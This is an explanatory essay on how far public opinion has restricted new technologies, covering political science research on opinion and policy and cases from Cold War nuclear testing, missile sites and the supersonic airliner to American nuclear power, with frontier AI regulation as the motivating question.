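# How far public opinion has limited new technologies, from nuclear testing to frontier AI

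## How public opinion can limit a technology, and how to tell whether it did

Public hostility has sometimes stopped a new technology, but it has often failed to. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, and in the late 1990s European governments halted approvals of genetically modified crops. Other technologies spread even though large majorities in polls wanted them restrained. Most Americans polled in 2026 are wary of artificial intelligence (AI) and favour more regulation, yet the frontier laboratories (the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable models) continue to build it. Whether public opinion will restrict them depends on how it reaches the people with the power to do so, and there is a fair amount of evidence about how that happens.

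A *binding limit* is a rule, court order, refused permit or lost market that stops or restricts a developer whether or not it agrees, such as the German law that required power companies to shut working reactors. *Absorption* means that companies or governments respond to public hostility with advertising, voluntary pledges, disclosure rules or weaker law, and development continues much as before. For example, an industry facing a pollution bill might publish a code of conduct, and the bill then fails. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with others, especially when they vote. Someone may want facial recognition banned but still choose a senator based on grocery prices.

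The *counterfactual* is what would probably have happened without the public opposition. If a utility drops a planned reactor after a protest march, but demand for electricity had already collapsed, the reactor probably wouldn't have been built anyway. *Preemption* is when a higher level of government cancels or forbids rules made by a lower one, as when a state legislature voids a town's ban on drilling.

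### The routes from opinion to decision

Opinion binds nobody by itself. Somebody with the power to refuse has to act on it, and who that is varies a good deal.

The standard route for public opinion to limit a technology is through elections. Voters reward or punish candidates, and legislators pass a statute. A national statute has the widest reach, but it needs majorities in Congress or parliament, and a well-organised opponent has many chances to block it. In about half of American states, citizens can bypass the legislature by voting directly on a ballot measure, such as a ban or a zoning change.

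Regulators and judges mostly do not answer to voters, but public anger still affects them. The research group AI Impacts looked at three technologies that societies held back despite their value, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* highlights the incentives of the officials involved. Regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes badly but get little credit when it goes well. Nobody holds them to account for refusing something good. A few memorable accidents are therefore enough to make them cautious, even if most of the public is not hostile. Opponents can also go to court, where a plaintiff needs an existing law but not majority support.

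Public opinion can also limit a technology through permits. A reactor, gas well or data centre needs a site, which may need approval from a county board that answers to a few thousand voters. A local minority with strong views can win there on a question it would lose nationally. But people can only oppose a permit this way if they can see and recognise what is being built. AI Impacts points out that anyone building a nuclear power plant will soon be noticed, whereas a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine.

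Buyers, employees and investors can also limit a technology by refusing to support it, with no official involved. A supermarket can drop a product, engineers can decline to work on a contract, and a bank can stop lending. If enough of them do this, the developer loses its market. That can restrict the developer as much as a law would, but it can also be reversed faster, because a supermarket can reverse its decision in an afternoon.

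### How often policy follows opinion

Political scientists have measured the link between public opinion and policy for decades, mostly in the United States and mostly on subjects other than technology. Page and Shapiro compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy (*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, 1983). When policy changed after opinion shifted, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy matched opinion most often when the shift was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

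Paul Burstein, a sociologist, pooled the published research in 2003 and came to a similar view. Opinion had a substantial effect on policy, which was larger on more salient issues and stayed strong after researchers allowed for the activity of interest groups, parties and elites. But his later review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), found that most often neither opinion nor organised advocacy influenced the policy. It covered articles published in 68 journals between 2000 and 2020 that estimated the influence of both together.

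It is hard to know how much weight to give either review. Burstein himself complains that the researchers showed almost no interest in whether the policies they studied were typical, and he thinks better measurement might again show a substantial effect. The older work is also biased toward finding an effect, because it starts from polls. Pollsters ask about issues in the news, and those are the issues on which politicians are most likely to listen to the public.

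A separate test is whether policy matches what the majority wants at a given moment, regardless of which way opinion has been moving. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips applied this test to 39 policies across the American states. States where a policy had more support were more likely to have it, so opinion clearly mattered. But policy agreed with the majority only about half the time, which is no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Both findings could be true if, for example, legislatures tend to act only once support passes 65%. Policy would then track opinion from state to state, while majorities of 55% would lose in every state.

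Later work broadly supports this. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* examined seven health and immigration questions and found that the mismatch between policy and majority opinion persisted in newer data, though it was somewhat smaller on some issues. States were more likely to bring policy into line with the majority when it was large. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, while earlier researchers had found that policies matched it about half the time. Some of that difference presumably arises because some bills never reach a floor vote.

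#### Whose opinion counts

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known and most disputed result in this field. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among Americans at the 50th income percentile, whom they called average citizens, and at the 90th, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also scored the positions of the main interest groups.

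When Gilens and Page tested the preferences of average citizens, elites and interest groups separately, each predicted policy. The regression coefficients, which measure how strongly policy moves with a group's preferences, were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three groups into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, close to zero, while the coefficients for elites and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Newspapers covering the study reported that America was an oligarchy.

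Bashir (2015) thinks the method could not have supported that conclusion. Rich and middle-income people mostly want the same things, and their preferences had a correlation of 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after a correction for survey error. When two possible causes are that closely correlated, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. To measure the problem, he generated artificial data with the same properties, setting the true influence of average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of elites. The method still estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials.

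He then counted the outcomes of the 185 questions on which the two income groups took opposite sides. The middle-income group got the outcome it wanted on 47% of them. The full model, which included elites and interest groups, explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians served middle-income people and ignored the affluent, because the two groups tend to rank policies alike even when their levels of support differ. Gilens rejected this argument in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, pointing out that the affluent were twice as likely to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this figure came from 5.1% of the data. Equal treatment of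 middle-income people on those questions would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the policies proposed.

The argument continues. In May 2026, Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* attributed the original finding to researchers' habit of analysing only the questions on which income groups differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”?* (2026) that most people had always taken such claims as relative, and that the rich do seem to have more say.

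On balance, money seems to help, but the stronger claim that average citizens have no influence looks wrong. The replies weaken the figure for interest groups much less, and that figure matters more for technology, where an organised industry usually faces a scattered public. Even so, Bashir cautions that business groups outweigh mass-membership groups in the data partly because more of them are on the list.

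When 80% or more of middle-income Americans favoured a policy change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when 80% or more of the affluent favoured one. Nearly everyone, then, has trouble changing policy. This difficulty can help either the developer of a new technology or its opponents, depending on whether the developer needs permission. A developer who needs none is protected, because opponents have to get a rule passed to stop the technology. But if the developer needs a licence or a planning permit, opponents have the advantage, since they only need somebody to withhold it.

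### Quiet politics

Nearly all of these studies discuss salience, or how much voters care about an issue, and the political scientist Pepper Culpepper based a theory of business power on it in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared struggles over the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. As long as few voters cared, managers generally got the rules they wanted, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise and informal committees with business members did much of the drafting. Once an issue drew wide public attention, a politician could win votes by defying the managers, and their expertise gave them much less influence.

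If Culpepper is right, a poll showing 70% in favour of a ban is weak evidence that public opinion will limit the technology. Respondents may sincerely hold the view but never act on it, and politicians can usually tell. The risk for a company is that people start to base their votes on the issue. The theory also suggests why the public's victories erode. The statute remains in place, but officials write the detailed rules and decide how strictly to enforce them after public attention has moved on.

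Kieslich and Lünich (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*. They write that public opinion can exert pressure only if an issue is on the political agenda. The German surveys they cite found that AI was not, because most citizens did not think it especially relevant to how they would vote. Yet particular uses of algorithms have provoked strong opposition. When the British authorities used an automated system to set students' final exam grades and most students got lower marks than before, protests forced the authorities to abandon it. The students knew exactly who had been harmed and by what, so nobody had to persuade them that algorithms in general were a problem.

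### How absorption works

A company that expects trouble can try to keep an issue quiet, or it can offer the public a concession. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether concessions work. By "preempt" they mean that a voluntary scheme heads off a law, which is absorption in the sense used here. They ran experiments to measure how three groups that press for environmental rules responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programmes. The groups were ordinary voters, activists reached through the conservation society Audubon, and government officials.

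Fairly modest programmes deterred all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The effect on activists and officials is surprising, since one might expect people who work on these questions to recognise how modest the pledges were. The result also gives rivals a reason to sign up together, because when only one firm makes a pledge, the rest of the industry still seems to need a law.

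The experiments captured people's reactions to a scheme, though, while a real campaign lasts years, during which a company can publicly break its promise. Company action might also strengthen support for a law rather than weaken it. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) considers both hypotheses. The second is somewhat plausible, because it is hard to call a rule impossible when several firms already follow it, and those firms may want it imposed on their competitors. A voluntary pledge is therefore weak evidence of absorption until one sees whether a law followed. Kieslich and Lünich report that some scholars already argue that AI ethics guidelines do not guarantee ethical AI and instead hold off stronger regulation.

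Timing makes all of this harder. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### The dispute over the historical record

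Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues that societies hardly ever manage to limit a technology. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he asks whether humanity has ever refused a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions, as electricity and printing did. He concludes that "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire held out against printing in its own script until 1727, Japan's shoguns closed their country for more than two centuries, and imperial China turned away British manufactures, but all of them eventually gave in. He considers nuclear weapons a partial exception, and notes that they are extremely hard to build and that the world has come close to nuclear war.

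Charlie Harrison, who studied protest movements against several technologies as a summer research project, disputes that reading because people can delay a technology even if it eventually spreads. The Ottoman delay in adopting the printing press lasted more than 270 years after Gutenberg. He also thinks general-purpose technologies are a poor comparison for frontier AI. Individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. He thinks closer comparisons are technologies with powerful corporate or state backers and opponents who feared a catastrophe.

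Harrison estimated how much protests mattered in each of his cases by taking the probability of the outcome with the protests and subtracting its probability without them. His estimates are 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear exit, 40 to 70 for specific emissions cuts that Britain adopted in 2019, and 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons.

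The Kazakh case shows why such an estimate has to treat related decisions separately. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov began protesting against Soviet nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, and that year the authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests they had planned. The site closed two years later. Protest seems to have been decisive in ending the tests, but giving up the arsenal that Kazakhstan inherited from the Soviet Union was a separate decision that owed much to American diplomacy, money and technical help. Harrison's estimate for the disarmament is therefore low, and treating the two events as one would give the movement far too much credit.

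These figures are Harrison's educated guesses. He based them on about two to four hours' reading per case, not on a model or data set, though he studied genetically modified crops at greater length elsewhere. He also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, and he says openly that he has taken part in protests against AI. His list can therefore show that organised opposition has sometimes beaten strong commercial and strategic interests, but not how often it fails.

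AI Impacts reaches a similar view from the cases of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for covid until several vaccines had passed ordinary testing and been approved. Public revulsion at much earlier experiments had shaped the ethical standards of medicine. Review boards enforced those standards, and a company that ignored them would have lost its standing among doctors. Public opinion can therefore limit what people do long after the public has stopped thinking about the matter, even when no mass movement is active, as none opposed the trials in 2020.

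By its own account, the review's weakest point is that it is often unclear who had an incentive to develop the technology. An earlier vaccine would have greatly benefited the world but perhaps not Pfizer or Moderna, which could already sell all they made. A company that passes up something it could not have profited from has shown little restraint. AI Impacts expect developers to profit more easily from the value of AI than from that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and to that extent the old cases make restraint look easier than it will be with AI.

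Suleyman is writing about centuries and Harrison about years or decades, so to some degree they are answering different questions. A ten-year delay is consistent with both views, and whether it counts as a success depends on what people wanted the time for.

### Four questions for any case

Newspapers will call a rule a ban whether it stops research, sales, a single building or only one kind of customer, so it is important to check what the rule restricted. Limits on use can also slow a technology's development, because engineers learn by building. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power stayed expensive partly because so few plants were built after about 1970. This effect would not apply to a technology that improves in the laboratory with few or no sales.

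One test of a restriction is how long it lasted, which is hard to judge on the day it is announced. A moratorium, which is a temporary halt set by law or by practice, can expire quietly or become permanent. A higher level of government can preempt a statute within months.

Public opinion deserves little of the credit for limiting a technology if another pressure was strong enough alone, such as rising costs, an accident or a rival industry. A producer's own interests can also contribute, as they did with CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer. Environmental groups campaigned against CFCs from 1974, and the United States restricted them within a few years. But by the time governments agreed to worldwide cuts in 1987, DuPont, a leading producer, had realised that global rules would create a profitable market for the substitutes it was in a position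 to make, so public pressure alone may not explain those cuts.

Whether opposition limited a technology also depends on whether the activity moved elsewhere. A county that refuses a plant may only send it to the next county, and a country that bans a line of research may find it continuing abroad or in secret. People who opposed the plant because of noise or water still got what they wanted, but those who feared the technology itself may have gained very little.

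## Weapons tests, missile sites and supersonic airliners, 1954 to 1987

During the Cold War the American government often developed the technology that people objected to, so no independent regulator could refuse it a licence. Opponents had to change the president's mind or persuade Congress to stop funding it. They succeeded several times, mostly against things people could hear, breathe or see being built near their homes. They had much less success against weapons programmes as a whole.

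### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Scientists expected an explosion equal to 6 or 7 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached American servicemen, the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Some of the atoll's islands remained uninhabitable for years. Officials blamed a shift in the wind, but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* cites a later government report that found the wind was not the cause and that the explosion itself had dumped the debris nearby.

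The disaster did not stop the tests. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" within weeks, and the Eisenhower administration briefly considered a halt. But the administration wanted to keep America's technical lead over the Soviet Union and saw no way to enforce an agreement, so it went ahead with the rest of the series. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* counts 67 American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958. The Marshallese, who lived closest to the explosions, petitioned the United Nations to end them, but they had no vote in American elections.

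Fallout became a domestic issue once it turned up in American milk. It contains strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium. The strontium settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and they had gathered 300,000 by 1970, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* recounts. Although St. Louis is more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site, the average child born there in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

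Public opinion also shifted towards limiting tests, though support was conditional. In 1957 Gallup found that 63% of Americans would stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal moratorium from late 1958, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961 and the United States soon resumed testing too. By September 1963, when the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, about 80% of the public supported it. President Kennedy had campaigned for the treaty that summer, so the 80% figure partly reflects his influence on opinion.

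The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States had conducted about 350 nuclear tests by the end of 1963 and conducted nearly 700 more before it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union conducted about 220 before the treaty and almost 500 after it. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the three signatories had caused most of the pollution, and the average amount of strontium-90 in the St. Louis teeth fell by half in four years, according to History News Network.

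It is harder to say how much of this the public deserves credit for. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that evidence such as the teeth roused the opposition that convinced leaders to sign, though an advocacy group of scientists could be expected to reach roughly that conclusion. History News Network more cautiously says that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty but that the uproar over children clearly influenced him. When he announced the agreement in July 1963, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had also given both governments a strong reason to reach some agreement.

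Public fear of fallout was only part of the reason the ban left out underground tests. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from abroad, but an underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake, and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. A partial treaty would have been easier to negotiate than a full one even if nobody had measured fallout in children's teeth.

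The public's priorities help to explain why the partial ban lasted so long without a full one. American military chiefs accepted the treaty in return for a promise of vigorous underground testing, and few voters minded. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. The treaty was a binding limit on fallout, but as a response to the arms race it was closer to absorption, because the bombs kept improving while public concern faded.

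### Missiles near the suburbs

In 1967 President Johnson approved Sentinel, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would fire nuclear-armed interceptors at incoming warheads. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had rejected the army's requests for years because he thought a shield would cost more than it was worth and speed up the arms race. Johnson overruled him, partly because he feared Republicans would accuse him during the 1968 election of leaving an "ABM gap". Worry about public opinion had therefore helped to get the system approved. Spinardi (2010) traced what followed in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, using the Nixon administration's archives.

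The army chose 15 areas for the installations, ten of them major urban centres. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because the Soviet Union would have to attack them first, and people who lived nearby also feared that an interceptor's warhead might go off by accident. Marchers shouted "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*. In a congressional hearing published as *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois listed protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. He said the choice of a site near Chicago had quite surprised him.

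The government gave way quickly. Opponents complained at an army meeting in Boston on 29 January 1969, and nuclearabms.info, an amateur history site, reports that Senator Edward Kennedy then wrote to the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, questioning the system's value. Laird halted the programme on 6 February, pending a review. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later explained that this was done "in order to pull the teeth of public criticism". Officials seldom admit to such a motive, so this is unusually good evidence that protest influenced the decision.

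In March Nixon announced a replacement called Safeguard, with up to 12 sites. The first two would be in Montana and North Dakota, beside fields of Minuteman missiles, the long-range weapons the United States would use to retaliate after an attack. He said the sites had moved because no system could defend the cities against a large Soviet attack. His advisers were also counting Senate votes. Four days before the announcement, one told him that Johnson's version had no chance and that even the modified one would currently lose by 58 to 42. According to Spinardi, the hardware hardly changed, and the National Security Archive describes the two systems' missions as essentially the same.

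The argument continued after the sites were moved, but different people took it up. Scientists from outside the government began testifying to Congress that month, and every former presidential science adviser opposed the system. The Senate split 50 to 50 in August, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour. Later votes were easier for the administration, although Congress remained reluctant to pay for more sites. One proposed site would have protected Washington, but officials worried that residents would object to the missiles and that people elsewhere would resent special protection for politicians.

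The case that protests brought about the 1972 treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two ABM sites each, is weaker. By then Safeguard's own builders doubted its value. An army analysis projected that its first phase would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military purpose. Nixon also wanted something to trade for limits on Soviet missiles, though Spinardi found no definitive evidence that he had always meant to trade Safeguard away.

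The strongest link between the protests and the treaty is indirect. Spinardi cites Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American negotiating team, who thought the fight in Congress had convinced Nixon that political support for the system would not last. If so, the dispute that began in the suburbs made him more willing to negotiate. But public protest had little to do with the final shutdown. The army declared the North Dakota base operational in the autumn of 1975, and the House voted within days to deactivate it. By then the country had spent over $30 billion on missile defence, in 2010 dollars. A 1974 agreement ruled out a second base, and even committed supporters found the expense of keeping just one hard to justify.

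### The supersonic airliner

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave along the ground, and people all along its route hear a boom like thunder. This was a problem for the American supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was to build mostly with federal money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was promoting the aircraft, needed to find out how much noise people would put up with.

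The agency picked Oklahoma City, where one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing. Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014) reports that the agency did not ask the city's residents or elected officials, though the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Aircraft produced eight booms a day, and 655 complaints arrived in the first week. NORC, the research organisation that the government hired to interview almost 3,000 adults three times each, reported 1,253 booms between February and July 1964.

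By the end, 73% of those polled said they could live with eight booms a day, and roughly a quarter said they could not. Gizmodo reports that 40% thought the booms had damaged their homes, and that the authorities received more than 15,000 complaints and 4,629 formal damage claims. NORC still concluded that an "overwhelming majority" felt they could learn to live with the noise.

That summarized the answers fairly but was a poor guide to what would happen next. Oklahoma City was about as friendly a place as the FAA could have found, and a quarter of the people under every flight path in the country would have been a very large number of angry voters. Acceptance had also dropped from about 90% in the first round of interviews. Residents may have been losing patience, or they may have been reacting to stronger booms, which averaged 1.13 pounds per square foot in the first 11 weeks and 1.60 in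 the last seven. Even the later average was below the 2.0 that the planners had scheduled for that stage.

In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted narrowly to end the airliner's funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. Yates, who had complained about the missiles near Chicago, led the opposition to the airliner in the House. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied to end the funding. By then the government had spent about $1 billion on the project without getting a finished prototype, and Boeing had abandoned its original design because it was too heavy.

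Cost was probably the stronger reason. When the House tried to revive the project in May, Boeing's chairman said that restarting it would take at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused. The record of Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, also suggests that the American one would have struggled commercially. Only 14 Concordes entered regular service, all with the two countries' national airlines. But noise also threatened the American airliner's revenue. In 1970 the FAA had proposed banning supersonic flights over land, which would have ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles and left far fewer passengers to pay for the aircraft.

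The project was also vulnerable because it needed a new grant from Congress every year. Its opponents could refuse the grant much as a county board refuses a permit, and the votes of a few dozen undecided members who disliked the bill were enough to do so.

The FAA made the overland ban final in 1973. Aerospace America attributes the ban to complaints about annoyance and damage from military flights, so people were objecting to booms they had already heard. The agency explained that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and that it did not object to speed itself. The rule lasted more than half a century, partly because for most of that time no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell, so hardly anyone had much to gain by fighting it.

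In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency missed the 3 December deadline and published its proposal in July 2026, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House had passed a bill in March to force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The ban was still in force when public comments closed in August. The FAA planned a second rule for later in the year, and the president's order calls for final noise standards by June 2027.

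The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would lift the speed limit but keep most of the protection from noise. An airline could fly supersonically over land only if the boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the average boom in the Oklahoma City tests, even in their quieter first weeks. If the rule takes effect, companies will have regained the right to supersonic flight over land largely by finding ways to keep people from hearing the boom.

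### The nuclear freeze

By 1980 most of the nuclear arms race was hidden in silos, submarines and underground test shafts. That year Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became known as the nuclear freeze, and polls typically found more than 70% of Americans in favour. As many as a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters in nine states approved ballot measures calling for a freeze. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

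The freeze ballot measures only advised the president, and the House resolution was mostly symbolic even before the Senate rejected a similar one. Congress kept paying for new missiles, although it bought fewer of some types than Reagan wanted. In 1984 Reagan carried 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The freeze had broad support but low salience, since many people who told pollsters they wanted it must have voted for a president who opposed it.

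Yet Reagan's language changed, and in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the protesters much of the credit. He interviewed former officials, including the national security adviser Robert McFarlane, who recalled that the White House took the movement seriously because it threatened support in Congress for new weapons. Wittner also argues that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev and the people around him.

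In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examines the narrower question of whether protest pushed American governments to seek negotiations, which is easier to show than whether it produced a treaty. The timing fits fairly well. Reagan put off talks on long-range missiles during his first year, then proposed them in May 1982, as the freeze movement was growing. Knopf thinks such movements work partly by threatening politicians at elections, and partly by strengthening the position of members of Congress and officials who already want talks.

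Others credit the leaders themselves. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) portrays Reagan as having hated nuclear weapons for decades. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates his turn towards conciliation to the start of 1984, after several scares the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that had alarmed Moscow. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) gives most weight to Gorbachev, who took office in 1985 with different ideas about security. On the treaty, the order of events favours Brown's view. The freeze movement had faded by 1985, and an agreement became possible only in early 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that it also restrict Reagan's plans for missile defence in space.

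These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different steps. Reagan first offered to abolish the missiles in November 1981, when huge crowds were marching against them in western Europe, and many people thought he made the offer because the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. Protest may well have led him to make the offer, which later succeeded because of Gorbachev. One of Reagan's remarks could support either side. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

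The campaign against the MX missile in the same years got a faster result. The Carter administration had planned to shuttle 200 of the new missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Ranchers, Western Shoshone people and eventually the Mormon Church objected, and Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981. As with Sentinel, the opponents had changed only where the missiles went, and 50 of them were later put in existing silos in Wyoming. Protest at a site did not always work. Women camped for years outside the Greenham Common air base in England, but American cruise missiles still arrived in 1983. The British government had a large majority and a strong commitment to its allies, whereas Reagan needed the support of western senators who were his political friends. Later opponents of civilian reactors and data centres also had specific sites to fight over.

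## Nuclear power since 1970

Opponents of nuclear power had more opportunities to block it than opponents of missiles had, because every reactor needed a licence, a site and years of borrowed money. Voters in Austria and Italy ended nuclear power in their countries. In the United States, which had more reactors than any other country, opponents lost most of the statewide votes of the 1970s, but utilities still stopped ordering reactors, mainly because growth in electricity demand slowed and reactors became too expensive. Opposition added to the expense, though probably less than either the industry or its critics believed.

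### American orders collapsed first

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped the deal would persuade utilities to buy reactors, and within a few years they were buying dozens. These figures come from Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history that the federal nuclear regulator sponsored.

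| Years | Reactors that American utilities ordered |
|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 22 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 |

Orders for new US reactors stopped for about three decades after 1978. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, had forecast that the country would have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000. It also expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of US electricity by then, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Nuclear power's actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

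The slump began with the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, which raised utilities' fuel bills and worsened inflation, making loans more expensive. A recession also slowed demand for electricity. Nuclear industry executives had expected the embargo to help them, since reactors burn no oil. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they were planning or building and cancelled nine. They postponed coal plants too, but reactors were affected more because so much of their cost comes before they produce any electricity.

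On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its cooling water and about half its core melted, although little radiation escaped. The decline in American reactor building began before the accident, though many people still blame the accident for ending it. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, the energy researcher Koomey and Nathan Hultman found that about 40% of all reactor cancellations by American utilities came before 1979. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

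Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that most of the cancellations still came after the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before 1979. To estimate the accident's effect, Poberejsky and Gex compared the United States with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble it before the accident. They conclude that the United States would have had about 200 more reactors without the accident.

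The estimate of how much the Three Mile Island accident reduced the number of US reactors in the 1980s is hard to believe. A reactor took roughly a decade to go from order to operation, so the collapse in orders after 1973 would have left the country with fewer reactors in the 1980s even without the accident. The related calculation that nuclear power could have supplied 94% of today's grid requires reactors about three times as powerful as the real ones. An effect on half-built plants is more plausible, because the regulator's new safety rules applied to them directly. The accident may also have prevented a revival of orders, but utilities had little reason to order anything in the early 1980s because they had far more capacity than they needed.

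### Losing the votes

Polls mostly showed support for nuclear power while its market was collapsing. In August 1975 the pollster Louis Harris found 63% of Americans in favour of building more plants and 19% against. That support was weaker than it appeared. In a 1976 Gallup poll, 71% thought it important to build more plants, but 40% wanted existing ones to cut their output until the government imposed stricter safety rules. In the Harris poll, 39% wrongly thought a reactor failure could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", a confusion partly due to the bomb tests of the 1950s.

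In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have stopped new reactors, reduced the output of existing ones and eventually closed them. The nuclear industry spent heavily against it, and opponents warned that it would wreck the economy. Its supporters exaggerated too, and one flyer referred to an irreversible commitment to a million deaths. The measure lost by two to one. That November voters in six more states rejected restrictions by wide margins. One activist told a reporter that the movement was winning overall despite its defeats.

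Days before the June 1976 vote on Proposition 15, the California legislature passed milder laws, partly to give worried voters an alternative. One of them barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. The federal government never met that condition, so what had looked like a mild concession blocked new reactors. A utility had to abandon its planned Sundesert plant in 1978, and nobody has started building a nuclear power plant in the state since.

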